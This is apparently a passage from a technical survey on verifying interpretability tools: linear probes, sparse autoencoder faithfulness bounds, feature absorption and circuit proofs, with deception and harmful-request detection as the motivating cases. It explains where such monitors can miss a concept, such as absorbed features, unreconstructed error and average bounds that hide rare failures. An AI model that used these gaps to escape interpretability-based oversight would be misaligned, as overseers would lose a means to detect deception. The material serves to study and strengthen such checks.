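A specification that constrains only a probe's score may not constrain the model's output. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and the probe uses only a while the head uses only b. On ordinary inputs a and b may rise together, so the probe predicts the output well. But a proof that a stays below τ doesn't restrict b, and a box around the data contains points where a is low and b is high. Rules of the form "concept implies output" have a related problem. If the head doesn't use a, the condition "a is at least τ" doesn't help the verifier rule out bad outputs on the box, so the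 proof succeeds only if the output is acceptable without that condition.

On Gemma, removing the shared features cut the truthfulness score by 93% and changed two thirds of the next tokens, so a bound on that score might partly restrict the output. On Llama, removing them raised the toxicity score, so even shared features don't always affect the score and the output predictably.

The separation is also partly built into the test, because Palit and colleagues chose the probe-only features for their absence from the trace of the output. If the traces are accurate, removing those features should have little effect on the output. The share of the score that depends on them is more interesting. It is about 60% for toxicity on Gemma, 29% for truthfulness on Gemma and practically zero for truthfulness on Llama. The test also measures only the effect on the next token, so removing a feature could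 still affect later text.

A probe for a property of the input isn't necessarily defective if what it detects doesn't affect the model's output. If a harassment report quotes an insult, a model can represent the insult as toxic and still continue with the harmless word "removed". Deception is a property of the model's own reply, so a useful predicate for it should depend on something that also affects the reply. Palit and colleagues tested a probe for whether a given statement is true, but did not test one for deception. One of the features that best predicted the truthfulness probe's score activates on names of cities and countries, which suggests that the probe depends partly on the subject matter of its dataset.

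Luikham found a similar gap for deception itself. Steering worked best with directions taken from the last token of the prompt. In scenarios where the model had spontaneously fabricated something, subtracting such a direction made 97% of the replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though there were few scenarios. But a probe trained to predict spontaneous deception from the same token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. A proved bound on that probe's score would give almost no information about whether the model goes on to deceive.

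## Whether a sparse autoencoder matches the model it describes

A feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can replace a probe in a specification, but the SAE is a second network that only approximates the model. Where the approximation is poor, a property proved about the SAE's features may not hold for the model. Two methods from 2026 bound this mismatch, one using a verifier to cover every activation in a small region and the other using statistics to cover the average over ordinary text.

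### Sparse copies and δ-equivalence

In symbols, an SAE computes the feature strengths z from an activation h and rebuilds h from them:

z = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc), SAE(h) = W_dec·z + b_dec.

In GPT-2 small, h has 768 entries, and the SAE in the verification experiments has 24,576 features. The function φ sets most entries of z to zero. It can be a ReLU, a version of ReLU with a higher threshold (JumpReLU), or a rule that keeps only the k largest entries (TopK). A transcoder, the type of network that Palit and colleagues used to trace toxicity scores, has the same formula, but its target is the output of the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. So SAE(h) should equal h, and TC(h) should equal MLP(h).

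In September 2026, two researchers proposed the first method for proving how far such a copy can be from the original in a language model. A copy is δ-equivalent to the original on a region R if no entry of their outputs differs by more than δ anywhere in R. For a transcoder, this means:

for every h in R, ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry. For an SAE, h replaces MLP(h). The definition comes from work on compressed networks, where engineers want to know whether the smaller network still gives the same results. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) uses almost the same condition under the name ε-equivalence.

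A small δ would let a proof about rebuilt activations carry over to real ones. If a linear probe has weights w, its scores on h and on SAE(h) differ by at most δ·(|w_1| + |w_2| + …). If the absolute weights add up to 10 and δ is 0.02, a proof that the probe stays below 0.3 on every rebuilt activation also shows that it stays below 0.5 on the real ones. With a δ of 50, the scores could differ by up to 500, and the proof would be useless.

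### Bounding the difference directly

Bounding the original and the copy separately and then subtracting gives very loose bounds on their difference. Suppose the original computes 2h and the copy computes 1.9h, for h between 0 and 1. The original's output lies between 0 and 2 and the copy's between 0 and 1.9, so the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 2. The actual difference is 0.1h, which is at most 0.1.

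The researchers therefore join the two into a difference network, f(h) = MLP(h) − TC(h), and bound its output. *ReluDiff* (2020) had shown the advantage of tracking differences by comparing two identical networks. It proved them equivalent after a single pass, while all the other tools tested failed to do so.

For each branch, the verifier computes a linear approximation and a range E that contains the error of that approximation:

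- MLP(h) lies in M_1·h + E_1
- TC(h) lies in M_2·h + E_2

The difference therefore lies in (M_1 − M_2)·h + (E_1 − E_2). If the copy is good, M_1 and M_2 are similar and mostly cancel. The error ranges E_1 and E_2 don't cancel, because each error can take its worst value independently of the other. An SAE is simpler to check because its output is compared with h itself, which needs no approximation.

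The thousands of features would normally make this slow. But on a box, the verifier can compute each feature's exact input range in advance, which fixes the linear approximation. It can then multiply the encoder and decoder matrices into a single 768 × 768 matrix, which cuts time and memory by a factor of about 32 for GPT-2. A typical sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop. The researchers also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check the steps they added to the verifier.

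The verifier can only check whether a given δ holds, so a search halves or doubles δ to narrow down the smallest value the verifier can prove. An attack looks in the region for the activation with the largest gap. The true worst case lies between the gap the attack finds and the smallest δ the verifier proves.

### Activation regions built from paraphrases

The regions come from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, the researchers picked a target word with many dictionary senses and replaced words before it with synonyms, since words after the target can't affect its activation in these models. They recorded the target's activation for every version of the sentence and drew a box around the results, much as Casadio and colleagues had done with altered sentences. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the median test box has a radius of 0.69 in its widest entry.

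As with those boxes, most points don't correspond to any sentence. A proof also covers only rewordings of one sentence, and replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change the meaning.

At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the bounds change as the rewording gets heavier. The SAE for this layer has 131,072 features and keeps the 32 largest. Over a box, the verifier often can't determine whether a feature will be among the 32, so it must allow for both possibilities.

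| Rewording | Undecided features | Median gap found by attack | Median gap proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (one word) | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Medium | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Major | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

For major rewording, the verifier can determine almost nothing about which features are active, and the proved bound on the gap is about ten times the gap found by attack. Some of that difference probably comes from looseness in the proof, since the bounds for GPT-2's ReLU features are tighter.

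In all five model families tested, the gap grew in later layers. The researchers suggest that later layers make more complex connections, which current SAEs and transcoders don't capture. However, δ is an absolute number, and activations also tend to get larger with depth, so part of the growth may reflect larger activations. Dividing δ by the typical activation size at each layer would help separate the two explanations.

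### Features that change when the wording changes

People who use an SAE to interpret a model usually look at the strongest features, so the researchers also measured how many of these stay the same. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists of strongest features divided by the number in at least one. In one example from Gemma 2 2B, an attack on a one-word rewording kept only three of the original top eight features among the top eight. The two lists contain 13 different features, so the index is 3/13, or 0.23. All four features with biological labels dropped out of the top eight. The researchers found that minor changes could replace the dominant features in all five model families.

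The attack searches the whole box, though, so the overlap it finds may be lower than any real rewording would cause.

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It compares the lowest score the feature can have in the box with the highest score each other feature can have. If fewer than 20 others can reach that lowest score, the feature is certain to stay. Only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, so the guaranteed Jaccard index is just 0.05 to 0.08. The other features may well stay in the top 20, but the method can't prove it.

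A changed list doesn't necessarily mean the SAE is wrong. GPT-2 changed its most likely next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases. Its processing changed in those cases, so a faithful SAE should probably show different features. This is a good reason to prefer δ as a measure of faithfulness, since it compares the SAE with the model on the same activation. But the features can still change when δ is small. If two features contribute nearly the same direction, one can replace the other with little effect on the rebuilt activation, even if their labels are quite different.

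Average results under ordinary paraphrase are much better. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. In the paper's smallest SAE for GPT-2, common features stayed active 99.8% of the time and rare ones 65.0%. In an SAE with four times as many features, which also kept more of them active at once, the rates were 95.6% and 58.5%.

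The rare features are the bigger concern, since a concept such as deception probably appears in only a small share of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues traced most of the loss to k, the number of features the SAE keeps active. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the rebuilt activations more accurate but lowered the stability of rare features by 14.8 percentage points. With a larger k, the scores just above and just below the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. An SAE can therefore match the model's activations better while its features become less reliable as predicates.

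### Training an SAE so that a verifier can check it

The researchers then retrained the SAE with the verifier in mind. They used a method from *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), which passes a whole set of inputs through the network during training and penalizes the size of the resulting output set. Here the output set contains the possible differences between the SAE and the model. The training loss is

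(1 − τ)·(reconstruction error at the centre) + τ·(size of the difference set),

with τ = 0.1. On the paraphrase boxes, this verification-aware training reduced the proved gap by about 90%.

That is a large improvement, but the gap is still large. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the median proved δ after training was about 50. Rewording the sentence moves the activation by only about 0.69 in the widest entry of the median box, so a difference of 50 would be far larger than the effect of the rewording. The actual worst case may be much smaller than the proved one.

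The researchers also tested boxes with the same radius in every entry. The table gives the median proved gap for the original SAE, for one trained on the worst points an attack could find, and for one with verification-aware training.

| Radius of the box | Original | Trained on attacks | Verification-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.98 | 30.22 | 30.38 |
| 0.05 | 67.71 | 40.59 | 40.26 |
| 0.1 | 320.36 | 173.97 | 94.60 |
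| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Retraining nearly tripled the gap in the smallest boxes. These boxes contain little besides the original activation, so the retrained SAE probably reconstructs ordinary activations noticeably worse. The researchers describe this loss as slight and as a known drawback of training for robustness. The original SAE could be the better choice for someone who mostly wants to interpret ordinary inputs.

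Retraining also reduced the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9 per activation. The researchers find this reassuring, because a network could narrow the gap by activating many more features, which would make it harder to interpret. But having fewer active features may remove distinctions that a specification needs. The old labels may no longer fit the retrained features, so someone would have to check them again.

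### From one layer to a whole model

Each of these proofs covers only one layer. To cover a whole model, the researchers propose verifying each block (one attention layer and one MLP) separately and then joining the proofs. Each block gets an input box. The verifier computes the set of all outputs the block can produce from that box and checks that this set fits inside the next block's input box. If this holds for every pair of neighbouring blocks, and δ is small in each block, the layer-by-layer guarantees hold for every input in the first box.

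So far the boxes are too small. For layer 6 of GPT-2, they would need to be about five times larger. The researchers suggest closing the gap by giving the verifier more time, enlarging the next box, or retraining parts of the model so that its outputs vary less.

Enlarging the boxes would probably make the bound useless long before they fit together. In the table above, another fivefold increase, from a radius of 0.1 to 0.5, multiplied the proved gap by about 160 for the original SAE and 190 for the verification-aware one. The paraphrase boxes have a different shape, so these numbers don't transfer exactly. Retraining the model itself seems more promising, although the proof would then be about a different model.

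Even a complete chain of such proofs would not show how closely the model behaves like the original when copies replace its layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls this replacement and distinguishes it from reconstruction, which is how closely a copy matches its own layer. The proofs concern reconstruction, because each copy receives the original model's activations. If copies replace every layer, each copy's input contains the errors of the copies before it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that tests with and without these accumulated errors would give similar results only if the copies were perfectly faithful. To cover full replacement, each input box would also need room for the previous copy's error of up to δ, which makes the boxes even harder to fit together.

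### A bound on the average loss

The statistical certificate does not use boxes. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first used SAEs to study why language models perform well on text they haven't seen, in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). They later used the same approach in *From Sparse Features to Trustworthy Proxies* (2026) to examine when an SAE is close enough to its model to be trusted.

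Replacing the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the rest of the model run as usual gives a proxy for the model. A restricted proxy can use only features that were active at least once on a separate set of calibration texts. The loss ℓ measures how badly a predictor does on a text, in bits per token, and L is the average loss over all texts of a given kind.

The derivation has two steps. For any single text,

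ℓ(model) ≤ ℓ(proxy) + |ℓ(model) − ℓ(proxy)|.

Averaging both sides over all texts gives L(model) ≤ L(proxy) + ε, where ε, the reconstruction gap, is the average size of the difference.

The second step compares the two proxies. If a text activates only features in the pool, the proxies are identical. Otherwise their losses differ by at most Δ, the width of the range of possible losses. If a share η of texts activates a feature outside the pool, then L(proxy) ≤ L(restricted proxy) + η·Δ. Together, the two steps give

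L(model) ≤ L(restricted proxy) + ε + η·Δ.

The argument works only if Δ is finite, but a model's loss grows without limit as the probability it gives the correct token approaches zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average every prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

The researchers estimate the three quantities on N new texts and add a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 95% confidence. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the restricted proxy's loss is 6.21 bits, the reconstruction gap is 0.92 and unseen features add 0.05, for a total of 7.17. With 10,000 texts, the sampling margins raise the bound to 7.92. A second version of the bound adds a penalty for the number of pools the researchers could have chosen, and gives 13.74. The penalty isn't needed here because the pool was fixed in advance.

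### Three models and the choice of layer

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compare the bound with the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. The table gives results for the smallest sample size they tried at which even the bound with the extra penalty is lower than that loss. All losses are in bits per token.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts needed | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
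| Measured loss of the model | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Measured loss of the restricted proxy | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Direct bound on the model, without an SAE | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Bound through the SAE | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Same bound with the extra charge | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

The paper acknowledges that a direct bound on the model's loss is much tighter. Bounding the loss through the SAE is worthwhile only as a test of the SAE, and beating a uniform guess is an easy test that a predictor using only token frequencies would pass comfortably.

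The reconstruction gap is more informative, and it can also have a confidence bound. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the measured gap was 0.92 bits on 10,000 texts. By one of the paper's lemmas, the true average is then at most about 1.15 bits with 95% confidence. This bounds the mismatch directly, without a comparison to guessing.

The choice of layer mattered a great deal for Llama-3-8B:

| Layer | Reconstruction gap (bits) | Proxy's top token matches the model's | Texts needed to beat guessing |
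|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | never |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | never |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | never |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

In the first three rows, the bound would stay above the guessing level even with unlimited data. At layer 30 the certificate passes easily, but the proxy's most likely next token differs from the model's a third of the time.

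Some of the trouble in early layers may come from the test itself. The Llama SAE normally keeps 192 features active, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reduced this to 64 so that all three models had the same number. At layer 30, allowing 128 active features cut the number of texts needed from about 5,000 to about 1,000. The early layers might also do better with more features. For GPT-2, the bound without the extra penalty hardly depended on the layer.

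This trend is the opposite of the verifier's results, where the gap grew with depth. The verifier bounds the error at the copy's own layer, while the loss depends on how that error affects the final prediction. An early error passes through many more layers before the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors in layers 4 and 8 of Llama-3-8B grew severely within one or two further layers, while errors in the last layers stayed nearly constant. They also found a smaller initial mismatch in later layers, so the shorter path to the output doesn't fully explain the trend. The models and SAEs also differ, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

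Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their result concerns only how well the proxy preserves the model's predictions, not the meaning or causal role of individual features. They also tested whether it matters which feature is active, by keeping the feature strengths but attaching them to the wrong directions. The reconstruction gap rose sharply in all three models, but they note that it would also rise for a dictionary that no human could interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on artificial data with known features, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

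### The worst case and the average

The two certificates fail in different situations. A proved δ holds for every activation in the box, including any that an attacker finds, but it covers only rewordings of one sentence, so proofs for 200 test sentences establish nothing about a new one. The statistical bound doesn't require a region and covers new text if that text comes from the same source as the sample. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, the bound was still better than guessing, but it wasn't when all the tokens were random.

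An average can also hide rare failures. For Llama-3-8B, a gap of 0.92 bits could come from a proxy that matches the model perfectly on about 95% of texts and is off by the full 17 bits on the rest. The certificate would be the same even if the rest were the deceptive or harmful texts. An attacker who can choose the input would look for texts on which the proxy fails.

A specification of the form "for every h in R" needs the worst-case bound, because an average gap doesn't limit the error at any particular activation. The δ values proved so far for GPT-2 would make the allowance for that error far too large for most probes. The statistical bound is tight enough to compare SAEs and to choose a layer. It can support a claim about how often the proxy and the model differ on ordinary text, but it can't prove that they never differ by much.

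## Whether an inactive feature shows that a concept is absent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations accurately and still have a feature labelled X that is often inactive when X is present. The specification "the feature labelled X is zero for every activation in the region R" can therefore hold even when X is present. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would list all the features a model uses, so that someone could check a claim such as "the model will never lie" by checking the right features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope presupposes a single correct list.

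### Checking that a feature stays at zero

A ReLU feature with encoder weights w and bias b has the strength max(0, w·h + b). It is zero exactly when the expression inside the brackets is not positive, so the specification is:

for every h in R, w·h + b ≤ 0.

This is the same kind of bound as for a linear probe, so the corner formula is enough to check it on a box. For a JumpReLU feature, the only change is that a higher threshold replaces the zero on the right. A TopK feature is harder to check because it is zero whenever k other features have higher scores, even if its own score is high.

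A proof that a feature is inactive doesn't show that the concept is absent, because the feature may fail to activate when the concept is present. Probes can miss concepts too, but misses are a bigger worry for features. A probe is penalized during training for missing labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE is trained without those labels and in a way that discourages features from being active.

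### Concepts with no feature, or with several

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. Even a large dictionary may lack one, because some of its features are never or almost never active. In a badly tuned SAE, these can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues.

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature in an SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on artificial data in which 3,200 known features shared 100 dimensions, and some features were far more common than others. The best type recovered 43% of the features, and all four recovered almost exclusively the most common ones.

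When a concept has no feature of its own, the developer will probably pick the feature with the closest label, but that feature may be much narrower than its label suggests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". On English text, it identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. A verifier could therefore prove that this feature is zero for a region of French sentences about living rooms.

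A concept can also be split over several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may become separate features for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Splitting is fairly harmless if the developer finds all the parts and bounds each one, but a proof about the comma feature alone does not cover question marks.

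### When a narrower feature takes over

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature exists and seems to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied whether features of Gemma-2-2B detect the first letter of a word. One feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead.

To test whether the second feature also carries first-letter information, the researchers set features to zero one at a time and measured how well the model could still name the first letter. For the word "short", removing the "short" feature reduced performance far more than removing any other feature. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, which showed that the feature had absorbed part of the general concept. They found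 absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

Their algebra shows why training favours it. Suppose harmful requests add (1, 0) to an activation, and requests about building weapons add a further (0, 1). All weapons requests in the data are harmful. A harmless request then has the activation (0, 0), a weapons request (1, 1) and any other harmful request (1, 0). An SAE with two features can represent these in two ways:

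| | Strength of feature 1 | Direction of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 | Direction of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | max(0, h1) | (1, 0) | max(0, h2) | (0, 1) |
| With absorption | max(0, h1 − h2) | (1, 0) | max(0, h2) | (1, 1) |

Both versions rebuild all three activations exactly. For a weapons request, the first version uses both features, with a total strength of 2, while the second uses only feature 2, with a strength of 1. If 5% of requests are about weapons and 15% are harmful in other ways, the average total strength is 0.25 without absorption and 0.20 with it. Standard SAE training penalizes this total, which favors absorption.

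The requests that activate feature 1 are all harmful, so anyone who looks at them will label the feature "harmful request". Let R be a box around the weapons request's activation, with h1 from 0.9 to 1 and h2 from 1 to 1.1. In R, h1 − h2 is never positive, so a verifier can prove that the "harmful request" feature is zero throughout R, even though R contains the activation of a weapons request. A linear probe that fires when h1 is at least 0.5 would fire everywhere in R.

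Certifying that the SAE reconstructs activations accurately would not reveal the problem, because in R the SAE reconstructs (h1, h2) as (h2, h2), with an error of at most 0.2 in each entry.

In real models, feature strengths vary from one input to the next, and the general feature may weaken instead of switching off, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. A specification that allows the feature a small positive strength could then be met even when the concept is present.

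A general feature can also replace its narrower ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, and compare the cost of one shared "fruit" feature with the cost of a feature for each. If k members of the family are active and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the others, the shared feature is cheaper once the penalty on active features exceeds

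λ = α²·k/(k − 1).

For two active members and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. On artificial data, the formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 tested settings. Above the boundary, one could correctly prove that the "apple" feature is zero on a text about apples.

### Different runs learn different features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their directions. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any other run.

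Some of these unshared features have accurate labels, such as one that detects abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would have found, and a developer who writes a specification for one SAE may find no matching feature after retraining it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this problem look less serious. The features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms, and each has little effect. Together, though, they span low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, even though each run divides them into different features. A bound on the activation's component in such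 a subspace would depend less on the run than a bound on one feature would.

### What label scores measure

The usual evidence for a feature's label is an automated score, which measures how well a language model can use the label to predict where the feature is active in other texts.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) computed such scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and for copies with randomized weights. The scores were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

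A random network hasn't learned any concepts, but its activations still carry information about which token it received. Its features were mostly active on one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Features that respond to only a few tokens are easy to label, so a high score for a feature labelled "deception" might only mean that it reliably detects the word "deceive".

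*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* varied the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with some parts held at or near random values had an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

A more basic problem for claims of absence is that people mostly check labels on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which reveals false alarms but not misses. In the weapons example, feature 1 would pass this check perfectly, although it misses a quarter of the harmful requests.

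### What the SAE fails to rebuild

The concept may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. The full activation is h = SAE(h) + e, where e is the error. A proof that certain features are zero doesn't restrict e, and the model's later layers receive all of h.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the error is not just noise. SAEs with larger dictionaries mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

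In a March 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the error contains information about harm. They compared probes that detect harmful requests from Gemma 2 9B's activations with probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of those activations. Using the reconstructions lowered performance by only about 0.002 on requests like those in training, but by 0.048 on new datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Developers would most want a guarantee on unfamiliar requests like these.

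### Features compared with linear probes

The same team found that an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect at this task, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on the new datasets. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

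Kantamneni and colleagues made the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard methods that use the activations directly. To imitate a practitioner, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measured it on test data. When SAE probes were among the options, they were picked for 14 tasks, but the average test result was slightly worse. SAE probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

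Studies of other kinds of data also favour probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structures, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses photographs in ten classes. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

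| Task | Linear classifier on activations | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Known artificial features | 0.974 | 0.88 (best type of SAE) |
| Helices in proteins | 0.85 | 0.73 (best single feature) |
| Strands in proteins | 0.82 | 0.51 (best single feature) |
| Classes of photographs | 0.998 | 0.897 (best combination of features) |

The linear classifiers had the advantage of training on labels, and the figures for photographs come from the images used for training. But anyone specifying a concept precisely needs labelled examples to test the predicate anyway, and can usually train a probe on some of them.

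Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not give better probes, because "harmful request", as a dataset defines it, need not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. This is a fair defence of SAEs as descriptions of a model. But a specification about harmful requests needs a predicate that detects them, and explaining why a predicate misses some doesn't make it detect them.

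### What newer dictionaries improve

Smith and colleagues saw Matryoshka SAEs as a promising exception. These SAEs have several nested dictionaries trained at once, and the smaller ones must rebuild the activation without the larger ones' extra features, which encourages general features to stay general. The team reports substantial progress against absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also reached 0.88 in *SynthSAEBench*, but in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* they were among the three types that recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features.

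Chanin and colleagues found that allowing more active features in an SAE tends to reduce misses but increase false alarms, and *SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off. Since misses are the dangerous error when inferring that a concept is absent, a developer should prefer an SAE with more active features. However, Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs agree less from run to run.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 approach that fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE and keeps the feature directions perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique description in terms of features. This addresses the ambiguity between runs more directly than a new type of SAE does, but it changes the model, and the proof applies only to the changed model. For a concept chosen in advance, the review still suggests that probes and other methods trained on labels may be more reliable.

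### Groups of features and causal tests

Features are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs are good at discovering such concepts, even where probes outperform them on known concepts. SAE features can also match expert categories that were not used in training. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, SAE features detected 58 clinical attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary and 5 for individual neurons. However, a feature with an F1 of 0.5 can miss many instances of its attribute.

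A larger dictionary could cover more concepts, but it also makes some of the problems worse. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agree less between runs.

Bounding a group of features together is more promising. In the protein model, a probe on all the features in one part of the network recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1, so the features together held most of the information even when no single feature captured it. In the weapons example, the two features' strengths sum to at least 1 everywhere in R, so a specification that limits the sum to 0.5 correctly fails.

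The developer has to know which features belong in the group. They can choose them systematically by finding the concept's direction u with a probe and weighting each feature's strength by how much its direction points along u. If the group includes every feature, the weighted total is u·SAE(h), apart from a constant. This total is a linear probe on the reconstruction, and in the DeepMind tests such probes did worse than probes on the activation itself. A complete group therefore offers little advantage over bounding the probe directly. A small group keeps the readable labels but can leave out an absorbing feature.

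Causal tests can help find features that were missed. Barez and colleagues list three: whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. The first is the most useful here, because if a developer removes the "harmful request" feature and the model still treats a request as harmful, something else carries the concept.

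Chanin and colleagues measure absorption by searching for features that take over from the general one. They take inputs that a linear probe classifies correctly but the general feature misses, then remove the other features one at a time to see which has the largest effect. A developer could do this with known harmful requests in or near R and add each absorbing feature to the group. The search finds only features that absorb the general one on the inputs supplied, and it misses cases where several features together take over from it. In Gemma-2-2B it also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

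Developers would have to repeat such tests for each SAE. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for one model with the same causal test. Every dictionary gave a direction with more effect than a random one, but the size of the effect varied widely. How well a dictionary reconstructed the activations did not predict the size of its effect.

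## Proofs about circuits inside a network

Removing a feature and watching the output change tests only particular inputs, so the result may not hold for others. A verifier can extend such tests to every input in a region, and so check an explanation of the network's computation. The explanation is usually a circuit, which is a set of neurons, image filters or attention heads that supposedly produces a behaviour without the rest of the network.

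Researchers test a circuit by patching, or replacing, the activations of everything outside it. Zero patching sets these activations to zero, and mean patching sets them to their averages over a dataset. If the output stays almost the same, the circuit suffices for the behaviour on that input.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this test into two specifications. Let G be the network, C the circuit and Z a set of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a photograph. Input robustness fixes the patched values and lets the input vary:

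for every z in Z, |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ.

For a classifier, C(z) and G(z) are the scores for the correct class. Patching robustness fixes the input x and lets the patched values vary over everything that the left-out parts compute on Z:

for every z in Z, |C(x, other parts as on z) − G(x)| ≤ δ.

Suppose a network computes y = n1 + n2, with n1 = max(0, 2x) and n2 = max(0, x − 0.8). The circuit keeps n1 and sets n2 to zero, and its output must stay within δ = 0.05 of the network's. At x = 0.7, n2 is already zero, so the circuit matches the network exactly. But on the region from 0.6 to 0.9, n2 reaches 0.1, so a verifier returns x = 0.9 as a counterexample. The circuit also fails patching robustness at x = 0.7, because patching can set n2 to any value from 0 to 0.1.

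Verifiers normally take one network, so Hadad and colleagues join G and a copy of the circuit into a larger network, much like the difference network for checking sparse autoencoders. For input robustness, both halves receive the same z. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x and the full network receives z, and extra connections copy the activations of the parts left out of the circuit from the full network into the circuit.

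The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. A part stays if the verifier can't verify the smaller circuit within 45 seconds. The baselines run the same search but test the circuit only on the given images, usually three of one class. The table gives the average number of parts kept and, for the baselines, the share of circuits that the verifier later confirmed over the whole region. The sign network classifies German traffic signs, and TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a runway.

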